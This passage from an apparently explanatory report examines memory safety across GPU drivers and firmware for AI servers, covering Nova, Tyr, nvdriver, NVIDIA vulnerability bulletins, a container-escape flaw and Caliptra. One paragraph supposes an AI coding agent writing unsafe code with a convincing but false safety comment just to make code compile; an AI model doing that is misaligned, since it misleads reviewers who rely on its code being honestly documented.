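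Programmers also need to watch for overflow in additions and subtractions. Zhi Wang, another NVIDIA engineer, submitted patches that reserve more working memory when the GSP manages virtual GPUs. Krummrich changed one address calculation to checked arithmetic when he accepted them, according to his reply, *gpu* (Krummrich, 2026). An overflow there will now return an error that the driver can handle, rather than cause a panic. The compiler had not required the change, so it depended on a careful maintainer.

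nova-core then sends the GSP some settings and starts it. At this stage, the firmware needs the host's help with a few steps, such as writing to a register, waiting for a value or restarting a core. It sends these steps as a list. Each has a number for the kind of step, followed by a C union, in which the same bytes can represent different things. The compiler cannot tell which one is present, so nova-core needs unsafe code to read it. In *gpu* (Courbot, 2026), a series of patches that tidied up this code, the reading looks roughly like this:

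```rust
if opcode != SeqBufOpcode::RegWrite {
    return Err(EINVAL);
}
// SAFETY: the opcode is `RegWrite`, so the union holds a register write.
Ok(RegWritePayload(unsafe { self.0.payload.regWrite }))
```

The unsafe code is short and easy to review, but the driver's trust in the firmware is much harder to remove. The firmware supplies both the register and the value to write, and Rust can check only that the register is inside the mapped window. An attacker who controlled the GSP could make the host write to almost any register on the GPU, but would probably gain little, since the GSP can already access everything in the GPU.

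When the GSP has finished starting, it sends a message, and nova-core requests a description of the GPU.

### Messages through a shared queue

nova-core and the GSP exchange messages through queues in shared memory. Each queue is a ring, so a message that reaches the end continues at the beginning. nova-core therefore handles a message as two slices, which are references that include a length. A helper type reads them as if they were one, and cannot read past the end of either.

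The driver converts the message number into one of the types it knows, or returns an error if there is no match. It then reads the fixed part of the message, or returns an error if the message is too short. Courbot's patches added a warning for when the driver leaves part of a message unread. He calls this a strong indicator of a bug.

These checks matter because an attacker may be able to change what the driver reads, as in the attack by Lin and colleagues. Nova's developers trusted the hardware a little too much at first. With the changes for Linux 7.3, the driver limits how much memory it allocates for a message from the Foundation Security Processor and rejects invalid queue pointers.

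Shared memory is also difficult for Rust because the compiler normally assumes that nothing else changes the data behind a reference while a program reads it, but the GSP can change it. Linux 7.3 added volatile access for shared memory, which makes the compiler emit every read separately, and the developers moved Nova's message queues to the new interface. This resembles SPARK's `Async_Writers` but is weaker, because the Rust compiler accepts code that checks a length and then reads it again for the copy. If the second value is too large, the driver might return an error or panic.

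### From a stub to Linux 7.4

Krummrich posted the second version of the Nova stub in June 2024, in *DRM Rust abstractions and Nova* (Krummrich, 2024). A version of nova-core went into Linux 6.15 in spring 2025. The next set of graphics changes added nova-drm, which was "still all stub work under construction" according to the merge message in *History log of /linux/rust/kernel/drm/mod.rs* (2025). By July 2025, the driver could parse the video BIOS and run FWSEC.

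The remaining code for starting the GSP followed in November. Wang (2025) reported in the mailing-list post *gpu* on 6 December 2025 that the developers had merged all of it into their shared tree. The first version did not cover every GPU Nova is meant to support. Linux 7.0 added preparations for Turing, and Blackwell support was still on a separate branch in March 2026, according to *gpu* (Wang, 2026), a draft of the vGPU patches. Official Linux had code for Hopper and Blackwell by August at the latest, since the changes for Linux 7.3 include corrections to it.

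Rust drivers for other GPUs advanced more slowly in the official Linux kernel during this time. Larabel (2026), in *NVIDIA's Nova Driver Continues Being Built Up In Linux 7.2*, found that Nova accounted for most of the Rust graphics work in Linux 7.2.

On 23 July 2026, Krummrich accepted the patches for starting the GSP in vGPU mode, and they went into Linux 7.3. They do not yet provide working virtual GPUs. Wang's cover letter, *gpu* (2026), describes them as part of a first milestone that lets developers test the start-up and upload vGPU types before the rest is ready. The Rust interface for fwctl, also part of that milestone, was in its sixth round of review at the end of June (Wang, *rust*, 2026). *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova* (Maldonado, 2026) reported in November that part of the vGPU support would arrive in Linux 7.5 and the rest in 7.6 at the earliest.

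The changes for Linux 7.4, which the graphics maintainers merged in October 2026, are a large step towards a usable driver. They add a memory manager for the GPU, page tables, interrupt handling and a device file that ordinary programs can open. Programs can use this file to find out the GPU's name, architecture and amount of usable memory. The developers also removed an older query and changed the interface, which suggests that no programs depended on it yet.

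But programs still cannot submit work to the GPU through Nova, so it cannot render a desktop or a game. It also cannot run CUDA, so PyTorch and language models do not work on it. The interfaces for submitting work and for computing were still topics for discussion in *Nova GPU & DRM Rust Workshop* (Krummrich and Hubbard, 2026).

Starting the GSP with the new file format in Linux 7.3 requires development firmware that is not in the standard Linux firmware collection, so anyone who wants to try Nova has to get it from a developer's repository. The developers say this is temporary while they move to a newer firmware release.

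### Which bugs could have corrupted memory

The table covers ten bug fixes from the public change log, some in Nova and some in the shared kernel code it uses. Several have only a short description in the log, so the assessments rest partly on how such code normally works.

| Fix | When | Could the bug have corrupted memory? |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds check one byte short in a video BIOS parser | July 2025 | No. Rust would have panicked |
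| Wrong length for messages from the GSP | December 2025 | Unlikely. The slice would have limited a wrong read to the queue |
| Missing padding in structures shared with the GSP | December 2025 | Unlikely, but it could have exposed uninitialised bytes |
| Unchecked overflow in the address for a firmware transfer | February 2026 | Unlikely. The GPU would have read from the wrong place |
| No limit on the memory allocated for a security processor's message | Linux 7.3 | Unlikely. The allocation would probably have failed |
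| Start-up buffers that might not live long enough | Linux 7.3 | Yes, if the GPU wrote to a buffer after the driver freed it |
| References in ioctl handlers with no limit on their lifetime (kernel crate) | Linux 7.3 | Yes. Safe code could have used freed memory |
| Requests continuing after device registration failed (C code in DRM) | Linux 7.3 | Yes. They could have used resources during clean-up |
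| Data without thread protection shared between threads (kernel crate) | Linux 7.3 | Yes, through a data race |
| Wrong ordering of memory accesses in the message queues | Linux 7.4 | Possibly. One side could have read an incomplete message |

The code checked that it had at least five bytes and then read up to the sixth. With exactly five bytes, C would have read one byte too many, whereas Rust's bounds check would have stopped the driver, as intended. Reading one extra byte is usually harmless, so the benefit here was small.

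The missing padding is a less obvious problem. C compilers leave gaps between some fields of a structure so that each field starts at a suitable address. If the driver sends the whole structure to the GSP, it also sends the bytes in those gaps. Reading uninitialised bytes is undefined behaviour in Rust, and the bytes might contain old kernel data. The fix gives each gap a named field that the driver can set to zero.

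The overflow involved a register that receives the upper part of a memory address. The code calculated this part with `(dma_start >> 40) as u16`. When someone compiled the driver for a 32-bit processor in August 2025, the compiler rejected the shift because a 32-bit number has no bits that high. On 64-bit processors it accepted the line, although the `as` conversion could discard part of a very large address. Timur Tabi of NVIDIA later added a check that the address fits. The transfer copies firmware into the GPU, so a wrong address would most likely have made startup fail.

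Three of the four bugs marked "yes" were in shared kernel code, so they could have affected other graphics drivers too. Fixing a bug there protects every driver that uses the code. Two of the three were in the kernel crate, which is supposed to ensure that safe Rust code is safe, and one was in the C function that registers graphics devices. The fourth bug, which involved the start-up buffers, was in nova-core itself, where the compiler could not determine how long the GPU would need them.

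These ten fixes are not a random sample, and hardly anyone uses Nova yet. Developers found most of the bugs while still building the driver, before attackers had any reason to look. The log suggests that reviewers should concentrate on the abstractions and on memory that the hardware uses, but it cannot show whether Nova has fewer bugs than a C driver of the same size would have at this stage.

### What an AI reviewer found

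An automated reviewer based on Anthropic's Claude posts reviews of many of these patches to a separate mailing list. It replied to Courbot's February 2026 cleanup patches about three hours after he sent them. For each of the first five, it explained the change and reported no issues.

Its comments cover more than style. It noted that the new warning about unread data does not appear if reading the message fails, and judged that this was intentional. For the union, it confirmed that the code checks the kind of step before reading the data, and that the safety comments are correct. Checking these comments could be useful because the Rust compiler ignores them and human reviewers can overlook a wrong one.

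However, these patches are a poor test of whether the bot can find memory errors. They were small and in their third version, and experienced kernel developers had already approved them. A reviewer that always answered "no issues found" would have done just as well. The bot was still in use in May 2026, when it replied to Courbot's patches for a build tool, *scripts* (Courbot, 2026).

Developers also use AI to write patches for the code beneath Nova. In July 2026, a contributor used OpenAI's Codex to help correct the safety documentation of a function for graphics memory. The old text described a pointer to a Rust object, but the function takes a pointer to a C structure inside that object. A programmer who followed the old text could have passed the wrong address from an unsafe block without a compiler error.

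## Tyr for Arm GPUs and the AI-assisted nvdriver

Tyr and nvdriver are Rust versions of working drivers. Tyr's developers are porting Panthor, an open-source C driver for Arm's Mali GPUs. Eric Hartford, known for the Dolphin language models, reverse-engineered NVIDIA's kernel driver with help from Anthropic's Claude and released nvdriver in late November 2026. Each Rust driver controls the same hardware as its original, so comparing the two is easier than comparing Asahi or Nova with any C driver.

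### How Tyr manages GPU memory

Engineers from Collabora, Arm and Google began Tyr in January 2025. According to the patch that introduced Tyr, quoted in *[PATCH v3] rust* (Ryhl, 2025), they had first tried to convert Panthor piece by piece, with C and Rust in the same driver, but gave up after a few failed attempts. A GPU driver's objects refer to one another in many directions, so there was probably no clean way to divide Panthor between the two languages.

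Tyr supports the Mali-G610, a GPU in the RK3588 chip used in single-board computers. As with Apple's GPUs, hardly anyone serves large models from these boards. In *Other rust drivers* (garethwebber, 2026), a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, a Tyr developer says Tyr's structure is similar to Asahi's, although the hardware and firmware interfaces differ. Tyr's developers have a large advantage over Asahi Lina because Panthor's source code already documents how to control the GPU.

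Much of the driver's work is deciding which program can access which memory. Almeida (2026) explains in *Building Tyr in Rust, part 3* that the hardware can keep up to sixteen GPU address spaces active at once. The firmware permanently occupies the first, and each program needs its own. If more programs need the GPU, the driver has to evict one and flush its caches. When a program uses an address with no valid mapping, the driver disables that program's address space for good. The program has to create a new one, but other programs can continue.

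Suppose a program has mapped a 64 KiB buffer and asks the driver to unmap 16 KiB of it, starting 16 KiB from the beginning. Two mappings must remain, one for the first 16 KiB and one for the last 32 KiB. GPUVM, a kernel component that many GPU drivers share, works out the steps, and the driver applies them to the page tables. Almeida reports that Tyr's code for this is safe Rust.

However, the compiler cannot check that the page tables match the memory the driver has freed. If the driver freed the middle 16 KiB but left the old entries in place, or forgot to flush the GPU's cached copies of them, the GPU could keep reading and writing memory that the kernel had since given to another program. An attacker could exploit this use-after-free by submitting GPU work that uses the old address. Rust abstractions can make these mistakes less likely if developers design them to, for example by having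 each mapping keep its buffer alive.

Tyr also needs all these mechanisms to start the firmware. The firmware file is divided into sections and specifies the address each must occupy and the access it needs, such as read-only and executable for code or writable for data. Tyr creates a buffer for each section, maps it at the required address and copies in the contents before releasing the GPU's microcontroller from reset.

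### A job queue in Rust

Once running, the firmware does much of the scheduling itself. A program places its commands in ring buffers, and the kernel driver assigns the program's queues to a limited number of firmware slots. When the driver rings a doorbell, the firmware starts reading the commands.

The kernel still has to hold back a job until its inputs are ready, for example while another job is drawing an image it needs. Tyr's prototype does this with the C scheduler whose lifetime rules caused the dispute with Asahi Lina. Drivers with firmware scheduling need only a small part of this scheduler, and kernel developers are writing a simpler job queue in Rust to replace it in those drivers.

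Ownership suits this task well, because a Rust queue can take over the job when the driver submits it:

```rust
let done = queue.submit(job)?;   // illustrative: the queue now owns `job`
```

The driver keeps only `done`, the job's fence, so it cannot free the job too early. If the driver destroys the queue early, the queue's clean-up code can cancel the waiting jobs and signal their fences with an error. Lina wanted the C scheduler to handle this case safely too. As in the Asahi driver, though, the driver cannot use ownership to determine when the GPU has finished with a job that has started.

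The official version of Tyr cannot accept jobs yet, so it could not put such a queue to real use.

### Tyr in late 2026

The first version of Tyr, in Linux 6.18, could turn the GPU on, read information about it and turn it off again. The official version could not start the firmware until Linux 7.3, almost a year later. Collabora attributes part of the delay to the interface for GPU buffers. Lina wrote the original interface. A basic version entered Linux 6.16 in July 2025, and the shared-memory version that Tyr needs followed in June 2026. As of August 2026, programs still could not create buffers or address spaces through the official driver.

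The developers' own copy of Tyr is far ahead of the official version. Almeida (2025), in *Racing karts on a Rust GPU kernel driver*, reported that the prototype ran the GNOME desktop and the 3D game SuperTuxKart and matched the C driver's performance. The official version lags mainly because other developers have to review each interface it depends on. In *Tyr GPU Driver*, the Rust for Linux project expects Panthor to stay in use for a relatively long time and Tyr to need a couple of years to catch on.

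### Why Panthor and Tyr make a good comparison

Most evidence about C and Rust comes from programs that do different jobs, but Tyr and Panthor are meant to do the same job on the same GPU, with the same firmware and application interface. The developers already run Panthor's tests on Tyr. Researchers could send identical malformed calls to both drivers on identical boards and record whether each driver returns an error, stops or corrupts memory. They could also check, for every memory error that developers have fixed in Panthor, whether the equivalent mistake would compile in Tyr.

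Comparing Tyr and Panthor by counting bug reports would be misleading, because Panthor has many more users, who find more bugs. Tyr's developers can also learn from Panthor's mistakes, an advantage that a rewrite in C would share. Tyr has also had an AI reviewer from early on. *[PATCH v2 01/12] drm/tyr* (Brezillon, 2026) includes a reply that the Claude-based bot sent about three and a half hours after a firmware patch arrived. A fair count for Tyr would have to include bugs in the Rust abstractions it depends on.

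The fairest test may come later, when developers add support for a new GPU to both drivers at the same time, because neither version of the new code would have a head start. For now, researchers could test the prototype, but its developers expect to change it significantly before they submit it, so the results might have little bearing on the final driver.

### What nvdriver replaces

According to SecurityDog's *NVDRIVER will Nvidias GPU-Sperren knacken und taktet die V100 höher* (2026), Hartford started nvdriver because NVIDIA's open kernel module does not support his Tesla V100, a data-centre card from 2017. HardverFokusz.hu's *Nvdriver* (2026) describes how he used Claude to work out the calls in NVIDIA's existing driver.

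nvdriver replaces `nvidia.ko`, the core of NVIDIA's kernel driver, but keeps NVIDIA's user-space libraries and firmware. CUDA and PyTorch can therefore run unmodified, which Nova does not yet allow. Memory safety is at most a side benefit of the project, whose goal, according to Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026), is to remove restrictions that NVIDIA imposes in software. These include limits on direct transfers between consumer GPUs, on the number of video encoding sessions and on virtual GPUs.

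The project lists nine generations of GPUs as supported, from Maxwell to Rubin, but testers have used it on only a few cards. Mark Bartlett read the code, documentation and issue tracker for InsiderLLM's *nvdriver Says It Unlocks What NVIDIA Kept From You. Yeah, Not Yet*, though he did not install the driver. The table combines his findings of 1 December with those of Langner (2026), in *nvdriver*, a day later:

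| Card | What testers reported |
|---|---|
| Tesla V100 SXM2 | Works, mostly tested on one server with eight cards |
| Tesla V100 PCIe | Works at the normal memory speed; hangs and produces invalid numbers at nvdriver's default speed |
| RTX 3090 | Runs CUDA in short tests; direct reads between cards froze the machine |
| RTX 3050 Ti Laptop | Runs CUDA in short tests |
| RTX 4060 | Runs CUDA in short tests |
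| RTX 3080 Laptop | The driver attaches to the GPU but does not start its engines |
| Turing card (TU117 chip) | The GPU's firmware never starts |
| Tesla P100 | Gets partway through start-up |
| CMP 90HX (mining card) | Fails during start-up |

These results will soon be out of date. Hartford released version 0.2 less than three days after version 0.1, adding support for starting more kinds of GPU. But no tester in either account had tried an H100 or a newer data-centre card, the GPUs that companies use to serve the largest models. Hartford advised the owner of a GTX 1650 that the driver was not ready for everyday use.

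For every family except the V100's, the project's documentation listed the code as "verified offline" when Bartlett read it, meaning that someone had run NVIDIA's machine code in a processor emulator and compared its behaviour with the Rust code's. This is a sensible way to check a copy, and AI can do a lot of it without any hardware. But an emulated processor has no GPU attached, so this method cannot test whether a real card responds in time or what happens when two programs use it at once.

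### The unsafe code and the memory overclock

Neither Bartlett's review nor the news coverage gives a count of nvdriver's unsafe lines, and such a count would leave out the driver's remaining C code. Linuxiac reports that version 0.2 moved more memory management from C to Rust, so at least some of this sensitive code was originally in C. Tyr's developers gave up on mixing the two languages, while Hartford is converting nvdriver in stages and releasing versions along the way.

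The most serious problem in Bartlett's review was that nvdriver overclocks the V100's memory by default, a fault unrelated to memory safety. NVIDIA specifies 877.5 MHz for the V100, but nvdriver runs its memory at 1,107 MHz, the speed of the later V100S. The Rust library's default is 1,053 MHz, but a setting in one of the module's C files overrides it for every V100 in the machine.

This accounts for most of the speed advantage that made headlines. In the project's own tests, the higher setting increased memory bandwidth by 27%, and the advantage in such tests almost disappears at normal speed. Langner adds that nvdriver was about 3.5% slower than NVIDIA's driver at generating text with llama.cpp, a program for running language models.

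The code provides some protection by never setting the memory above 1,107 MHz and by reducing the speed in steps after a GPU fault. But by then the running job has already failed, and one user got crashes and unusable results until he returned to the normal speed. The compiler accepts 82, the setting for 1,107 MHz, like any other integer. A contract could set a maximum, but the engineer writing it would still have to know what a particular card can tolerate.

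### Can a safe language make AI-written drivers trustworthy?

Rust applies the same rules to AI-written code as to human-written code, so a reviewer looking for memory errors can still start with the unsafe blocks. This helps when a model can write code faster than people can read it. Hartford is already looking for co-maintainers, and the project had more than 740 forks (copies that others can modify) by 3 December.

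The advantage shrinks if the model uses unsafe code freely. An AI agent that keeps editing until a program compiles may end up with an unsafe block and a convincing but false safety comment, which the Rust compiler will accept. For AI-written drivers, it would make sense to keep all unsafe code in a few small files that a human has to approve, and to require machine-checked proofs for the most dangerous parts. Tools such as Verus make such proofs more realistic than they were when NVIDIA chose SPARK.

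Copying an existing driver can also reproduce mistakes in its logic. If NVIDIA's driver fails to check whether a program may use a certain function, a faithful Rust version would omit the check too, and the comparison in the emulator would still pass. nvdriver is based on one release of NVIDIA's driver, 580.178.04, so when NVIDIA fixes a flaw in a later release, someone has to find out whether nvdriver has it too.

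The features that nvdriver enables add to the errors that the Rust compiler cannot catch. For direct transfers between GPUs, the driver must give one card access to another card's memory. If it grants access to the wrong range, a program could read another customer's model weights even though the Rust code makes no invalid memory access. Companies with valuable weights have little reason to switch to nvdriver at this stage, even though most of it is written in a safer language than NVIDIA's own driver.

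### DRM's plan to refuse new C drivers

Canal credits Rust's progress in DRM partly to maintainers who were willing to take a risk on it. In her September 2025 slides, she asked whether Rust was the new standard there and answered, "For new drivers, maybe." Dave Airlie, one of the maintainers, was more definite in December 2025, saying that DRM was only "about a year away" from refusing new drivers in C and requiring Rust, according to LWN's report *The state of the kernel Rust experiment*.

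Some critics saw this as a broken promise. Linux creator Linus Torvalds had written that February that nobody would be forced to learn Rust and that developers could keep working only in C. Defenders replied that DRM's maintainers were making the choice for their own subsystem. That addresses who decides, but a C programmer who wants to contribute a new GPU driver would still have to learn Rust. Another concern was that future drivers would not work on computers whose processors cannot run the kernel's Rust code.

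LWN's readers discussed the plan in *No resistance to change?* (patrick_g, 2025). One pointed out that DRM has a few large drivers, each covering many similar devices, so a new driver is a rare, long-term commitment, and it is reasonable to choose its language with the distant future in mind. The plan also did not require anyone to rewrite an existing driver in Rust before adding features to it. Others warned against promising too much and mentioned a security hole in a Rust tar library that came from an ambiguous file format.

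As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the rule has taken effect. The rule would be hard to apply today because the official kernel still has no Rust driver that can run an application on a GPU, and the Rust interfaces for display drivers are incomplete. A company with a new GPU would have to help build the missing interfaces before it could finish its driver, much as Lina did.

Even once in force, the rule would not apply to most of the code on today's servers. NVIDIA distributes its driver outside official Linux, where DRM's maintainers have no authority, and existing C drivers can keep adding support for new GPUs. New Rust drivers will also still depend on shared C code. Collabora's *Linux 7.3* describes fixes for data races in DRM's display bridge code, where the kernel read and changed lists without holding the right lock.

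## How much of the accelerator stack is covered

An NVIDIA server that runs language models uses SPARK for parts of its boot and security firmware. Some of its container tools are written in Go, another memory-safe language. Almost everything between these layers is written in C and C++. NVIDIA keeps the source code of several layers private, so outsiders cannot calculate an exact share, but memory-safe or verified code is probably a very small part of the total.

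### From the boot ROM to the container tools

The table starts at the bottom of the stack. "Not public" marks what NVIDIA does not disclose.

| Layer | Language | Size | Safe or verified version | Is that version in production? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | SPARK in parts; the rest not public | Not public | The SPARK parts | Yes, but the chips are not public |
| Security processors | SPARK and probably C; the split is not public | Not public | Firmware authentication and other root-of-trust code in SPARK | Yes, but the processors are not public |
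| GSP firmware | Probably mostly C | 62 MB in one delivery to the Linux firmware collection | Parts of the kernel that keeps its partitions apart | Probably |
| Linux kernel modules | C | Roughly a million lines | Nova, in Rust; nvdriver, in Rust and C | No |
| vGPU manager | Probably C and C++ | Not public | Nova's planned vGPU support | No |
| User-mode driver and CUDA libraries | Mostly C++ | Probably most of the 505 MB driver package, plus separate CUDA downloads | None known | No |
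| GPU compilers | Mostly C++ | Not public | NAK, in Rust, for graphics programs | Yes on Linux desktops, but not for CUDA |
| Container tools | Go and C | Small; the source is public | The Go parts | Yes |

The 505 MB figure comes from TousLesDrivers' *Drivers NVIDIA Data Center Driver 615.71.09* (2026), which lists NVIDIA's September 2026 driver for Linux servers. The package supports GPUs from the Turing generation's T4 to Blackwell's B300 and includes the kernel modules, the user-mode driver and the GSP firmware. These sizes are only a rough guide to how much code could contain bugs. NVIDIA compresses the package, and the million lines of kernel source include a lot of generated code and definitions, so Nova will not need a million lines of Rust to do the same job.

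The kernel layer consists of several modules, and a call to one can trigger a bug in another. Quarkslab's exploit began by asking `nvidia-uvm`, the module that lets the processor and the GPU share memory addresses, to map a kind of memory that belongs to no device. `nvidia-uvm` passed the request to the main module, `nvidia`, which looked for the device and followed a null pointer. A Rust replacement for one module would still have to handle whatever the C code in the other passes to it.

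NVIDIA fixed the resulting use-after-free by adding a safer way to allocate the record that the crash had left behind. Quarkslab found only one function that used the new method. Many other functions still kept the record on the stack, where a crash at the wrong moment could cause the same problem, although Quarkslab did not test this.

News reports can overstate the coverage. *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features* (Ferreira, 2026) describes nvdriver as written in Rust, although part of it is still in C.

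### A container escape without a memory error

A memory-safe language may do little to prevent other kinds of mistakes, as the container tools show. A container packages a program with the files it needs and runs it on the host's kernel, separated from other programs. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives the container access to the GPU by running a helper program on the host, with administrator rights, before the container starts.

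In July 2025, the security firm Wiz disclosed a flaw in this step, CVE-2025-23266. The helper accepted environment variables from the container image, including `LD_PRELOAD`, which makes Linux load a chosen library into a program as it starts. With a three-line image definition, an attacker could add a malicious library to the image and set the variable to its location. The helper would then run the attacker's code with administrator privileges on the host.

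On a shared server, the attacker could go on to access other customers' models. This attack never read or wrote memory out of bounds, so neither a rewrite in Rust nor a silver-level SPARK proof would have stopped it. Only a specification that barred the image's settings from influencing programs outside the container would have ruled it out.

### Mesa's Rust compiler for NVIDIA GPUs

GPU compilers also process untrusted input. Web pages can send small graphics programs, called shaders, to the browser, and the driver compiles them for the GPU. A malicious shader could exploit a memory error in the compiler and take over the process the compiler runs in.

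NAK is a shader compiler for NVIDIA GPUs, written in Rust, that Faith Ekstrand of Collabora began for Mesa. C code in Mesa first translates the shader into a common intermediate form and optimises it. NAK then chooses NVIDIA instructions, assigns registers and writes out the machine code. It is part of NVK, Mesa's Vulkan driver for NVIDIA GPUs, which has been ready for everyday use on Linux since 2024. In the kernel, NVK relies on Nouveau, an older driver written in C.

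NAK is therefore the only Rust component in the table that already does useful work on ordinary NVIDIA GPUs, but it cannot replace NVIDIA's CUDA compiler. Some programs, such as llama.cpp, can run language models through Vulkan, but companies that serve large models on NVIDIA GPUs mostly use CUDA.

Rust protects the compiler itself, not the shaders it produces. If NAK miscalculates an address, the shader can read the wrong part of GPU memory even though NAK's own code is memory-safe. The GPU's page tables should then limit the damage to one process.

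### Sorting NVIDIA's 2026 bulletins

On 30 September 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 114 vulnerabilities in its GPU software, more than seven times as many as in its May bulletin. The code can hardly have become seven times worse in four months, so the increase probably reflects how thoroughly people searched it. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) and WinFuture's *Nvidia stellt wichtigen Sicherheits-Patch für ältere GeForce-GPUs bereit* (2026) together give these figures:

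| Product | Critical | High | Medium | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU display driver, which servers also use | 0 | 63 | 35 | 98 |
| vGPU software | 1 | 13 | 2 | 16 |

NVIDIA rated 14 of the 16 vGPU flaws high or critical, compared with 63 of the 98 in the display driver. The worst, CVE-2026-47574, scored 9.9 out of 10 and was in the vGPU manager for Linux. This software sits between the host and its customers' virtual machines, so a flaw in it may let one customer reach the others.

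Security NEXT reports that the 98 display driver flaws are in the Windows and Linux kernel layers, firmware and other parts, but does not give a count for each. They include use-after-free errors, integer overflows and out-of-bounds memory accesses, but also faulty access control. Nova could replace only the code behind the Linux kernel flaws. SPARK could replace code behind some of the firmware flaws, but if those flaws were in the GSP's main firmware, NVIDIA would first have to extend its use of SPARK well beyond today's small components.

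The May bulletin allows a finer sort. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) lists 15 vulnerabilities, while TechRadar counted 14. The next table covers eight that affect Linux servers:

| Component | Vulnerabilities | In code that NVIDIA is known to write in SPARK? | In code that Nova would replace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel driver | CVE-2026-24187: use-after-free; CVE-2026-24194: faulty permission handling | No | Yes |
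| Linux driver and vGPU manager | CVE-2026-24197: insecure default setting | No | Yes, at least in the Linux driver |
| vGPU manager | CVE-2026-24192: wrong number conversion; CVE-2026-24200: use-after-free; CVE-2026-24201: out-of-bounds access | No | Perhaps |
| vGPU manager, possibly in code it shares with the driver | CVE-2026-24182 and CVE-2026-24199: locks that the driver fails to release | No | Perhaps |

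Nova would replace the code behind three of the eight entries, and perhaps all eight if its vGPU support covers everything that NVIDIA's manager does. None of the eight was in a component that NVIDIA is known to write in SPARK. That could be because the SPARK code has few bugs or because hardly anyone outside NVIDIA can examine it. Eight entries are also too few to estimate shares for the 114 flaws in September.

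The UAE Cyber Security Council describes CVE-2026-24187, the worst of the eight, as a flaw in the Linux display driver. Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities (May 2026)* (2026) lists the same flaw for the vGPU manager, along with the two lock problems. The two products evidently share code, so a host that kept NVIDIA's vGPU manager might also keep the flawed kernel code, even after other servers had switched to Nova.

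Flaws in the vGPU manager itself can be just as dangerous. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24200* describes a use-after-free of stack memory that could lead to code execution. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Incorrect Conversion between Numeric Types in NVIDIA vGPU software* (2026), the number conversion error could also lead to code execution, and an ordinary local user could trigger it. For the out-of-bounds access, GCVE's *CVE-2026-24201* (2026) lists data tampering, denial of service and information disclosure, but not code execution.

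Replacing the code would not necessarily remove all these bugs. Vulners' *CVE-2026-24194* describes a permission error in a kernel handler that could let a user run code with higher privileges. A Rust driver could contain the same error. The insecure default described in Cybersecurity Help's *Insecure Default Initialization of Resource in NVIDIA vGPU software* (2026) is a poor choice of setting, which a compiler cannot detect.

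Nova does not support older data-centre cards. The September bulletin also covers Maxwell, Pascal and Volta GPUs, including several Tesla cards for servers. WinFuture reports that NVIDIA ended regular support for these generations in October 2025 but plans to provide security fixes until October 2028. Owners of these cards will depend on NVIDIA's C driver, Nouveau or an experiment such as nvdriver.

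### Will the vGPU code be in Rust?

The vGPU manager had the most severe flaw in September, so the programming language of its replacement is especially important. Linux developers argued about which language to use in September 2024, when NVIDIA first proposed vGPU support for the mainline Linux kernel. Airlie, the DRM maintainer, wanted the core driver written in Rust because NVIDIA's firmware interface is unstable. New firmware can change the memory requirements, message queue layout and startup steps.

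Gunthorpe (2024), in *[RFC 00/29] Introduce NVIDIA GPU Virtualization (vGPU) Support*, objected that VFIO, which vGPU support needs, could not depend on Rust yet. Gunthorpe, who works at NVIDIA, was mainly concerned about backporting, which means adapting new code to the older kernels that many companies still run. He warned that if the official version had to be in Rust, the vGPU code would stay outside official Linux and remain in C.

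He also doubted that Rust would help much when the start-up steps change, since programmers need a separate branch for each version in any language. He expected most of the benefit to come from encoding commands correctly. As a compromise, he suggested a Rust core could offer C functions for VFIO to use, behind a build option. Some code would be duplicated for a while, but developers could find out how hard it was to backport Rust.

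Nova's developers have since written the code that starts the GSP in vGPU mode in Rust, so Airlie's view prevailed for the core. Gunthorpe's compromise would still leave a weak point if a C module received the virtual machines' requests and passed them to a Rust core, because an attacker in a virtual machine would reach the C code first. That module would be one of the most valuable parts to write in Rust for protecting customers from each other.

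### AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon

AMD's Linux driver, amdgpu, is written in C and is part of the mainline kernel. The driver has several million lines, most of them automatically generated hardware register definitions. Intel's two main Linux GPU drivers, i915 and the newer Xe, are also written in C. DRM's plan to require Rust for new drivers would not affect any of these three.

AMD and Intel GPUs also depend on closed firmware. AMD's firmware handles start-up, power management and some of the scheduling. On recent Intel GPUs, firmware on a small processor called the GuC schedules work. The drivers load the firmware as signed binaries, so anyone can read the C code that sends messages to it, but not the code that parses those messages.

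Google and Amazon mostly rent out their accelerators instead of selling them. Amazon publishes the C source of the kernel driver for its Trainium and Inferentia chips, but not the chips' firmware. Google discloses little about the software inside its TPUs. Either company may use Rust or formal proof on these chips, but customers have no practical way to check.

Among these companies, NVIDIA's use of formally verified firmware is the best documented. This may be partly because AdaCore has publicized it, so the others may also verify some of their firmware.

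### Caliptra's Rust firmware

In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra, an alternative to closed boot firmware. Caliptra is a design for a root of trust, a block of hardware with its own small RISC-V processor, which manufacturers can build into data-centre chips such as CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators. The hardware design and firmware are both open source, and the firmware is mostly written in Rust.

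When the chip starts, code in Caliptra's ROM checks the signature on the rest of Caliptra's firmware, using public keys that it compares with a hash stored permanently in the chip. It then hashes the firmware and combines the result with a secret unique to the chip to derive new keys. If someone changes the firmware, the hash and the derived keys also change, so the altered version cannot be mistaken for the original.

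Caliptra also records hashes of other firmware on the chip and signs a report of them, which a company can check before it sends model weights to the machine. In the first version, the chip's other boot code decided what to run, and Caliptra mainly measured and reported it. The second version can also authenticate and load firmware for the rest of the chip, so a bug in that version could do more harm.

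Caliptra's developers test whether the compiled ROM contains a call to Rust's panic handler, because a panic could stop the chip at start-up. The ROM passes only if, for each possible failure, the programmers have handled it explicitly or the compiler has determined that it cannot happen and removed the check.

This provides part of what SPARK offers at silver level and requires much less training. It covers only the errors that the compiler would have turned into panics. It does not show that the unsafe code is correct, or that the ROM compares the right key with the right hash. However, outsiders can read Caliptra's code and run the test, whereas they have to trust NVIDIA's account of its SPARK proofs.

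Although Caliptra is open source, buyers still rely on the chip maker to disclose whether a particular accelerator contains it, which version it uses and how much of the other firmware depends on it. A GPU could have Caliptra's Rust root of trust and still run tens of megabytes of closed C firmware on its other processors.

### How much a small verified core can protect

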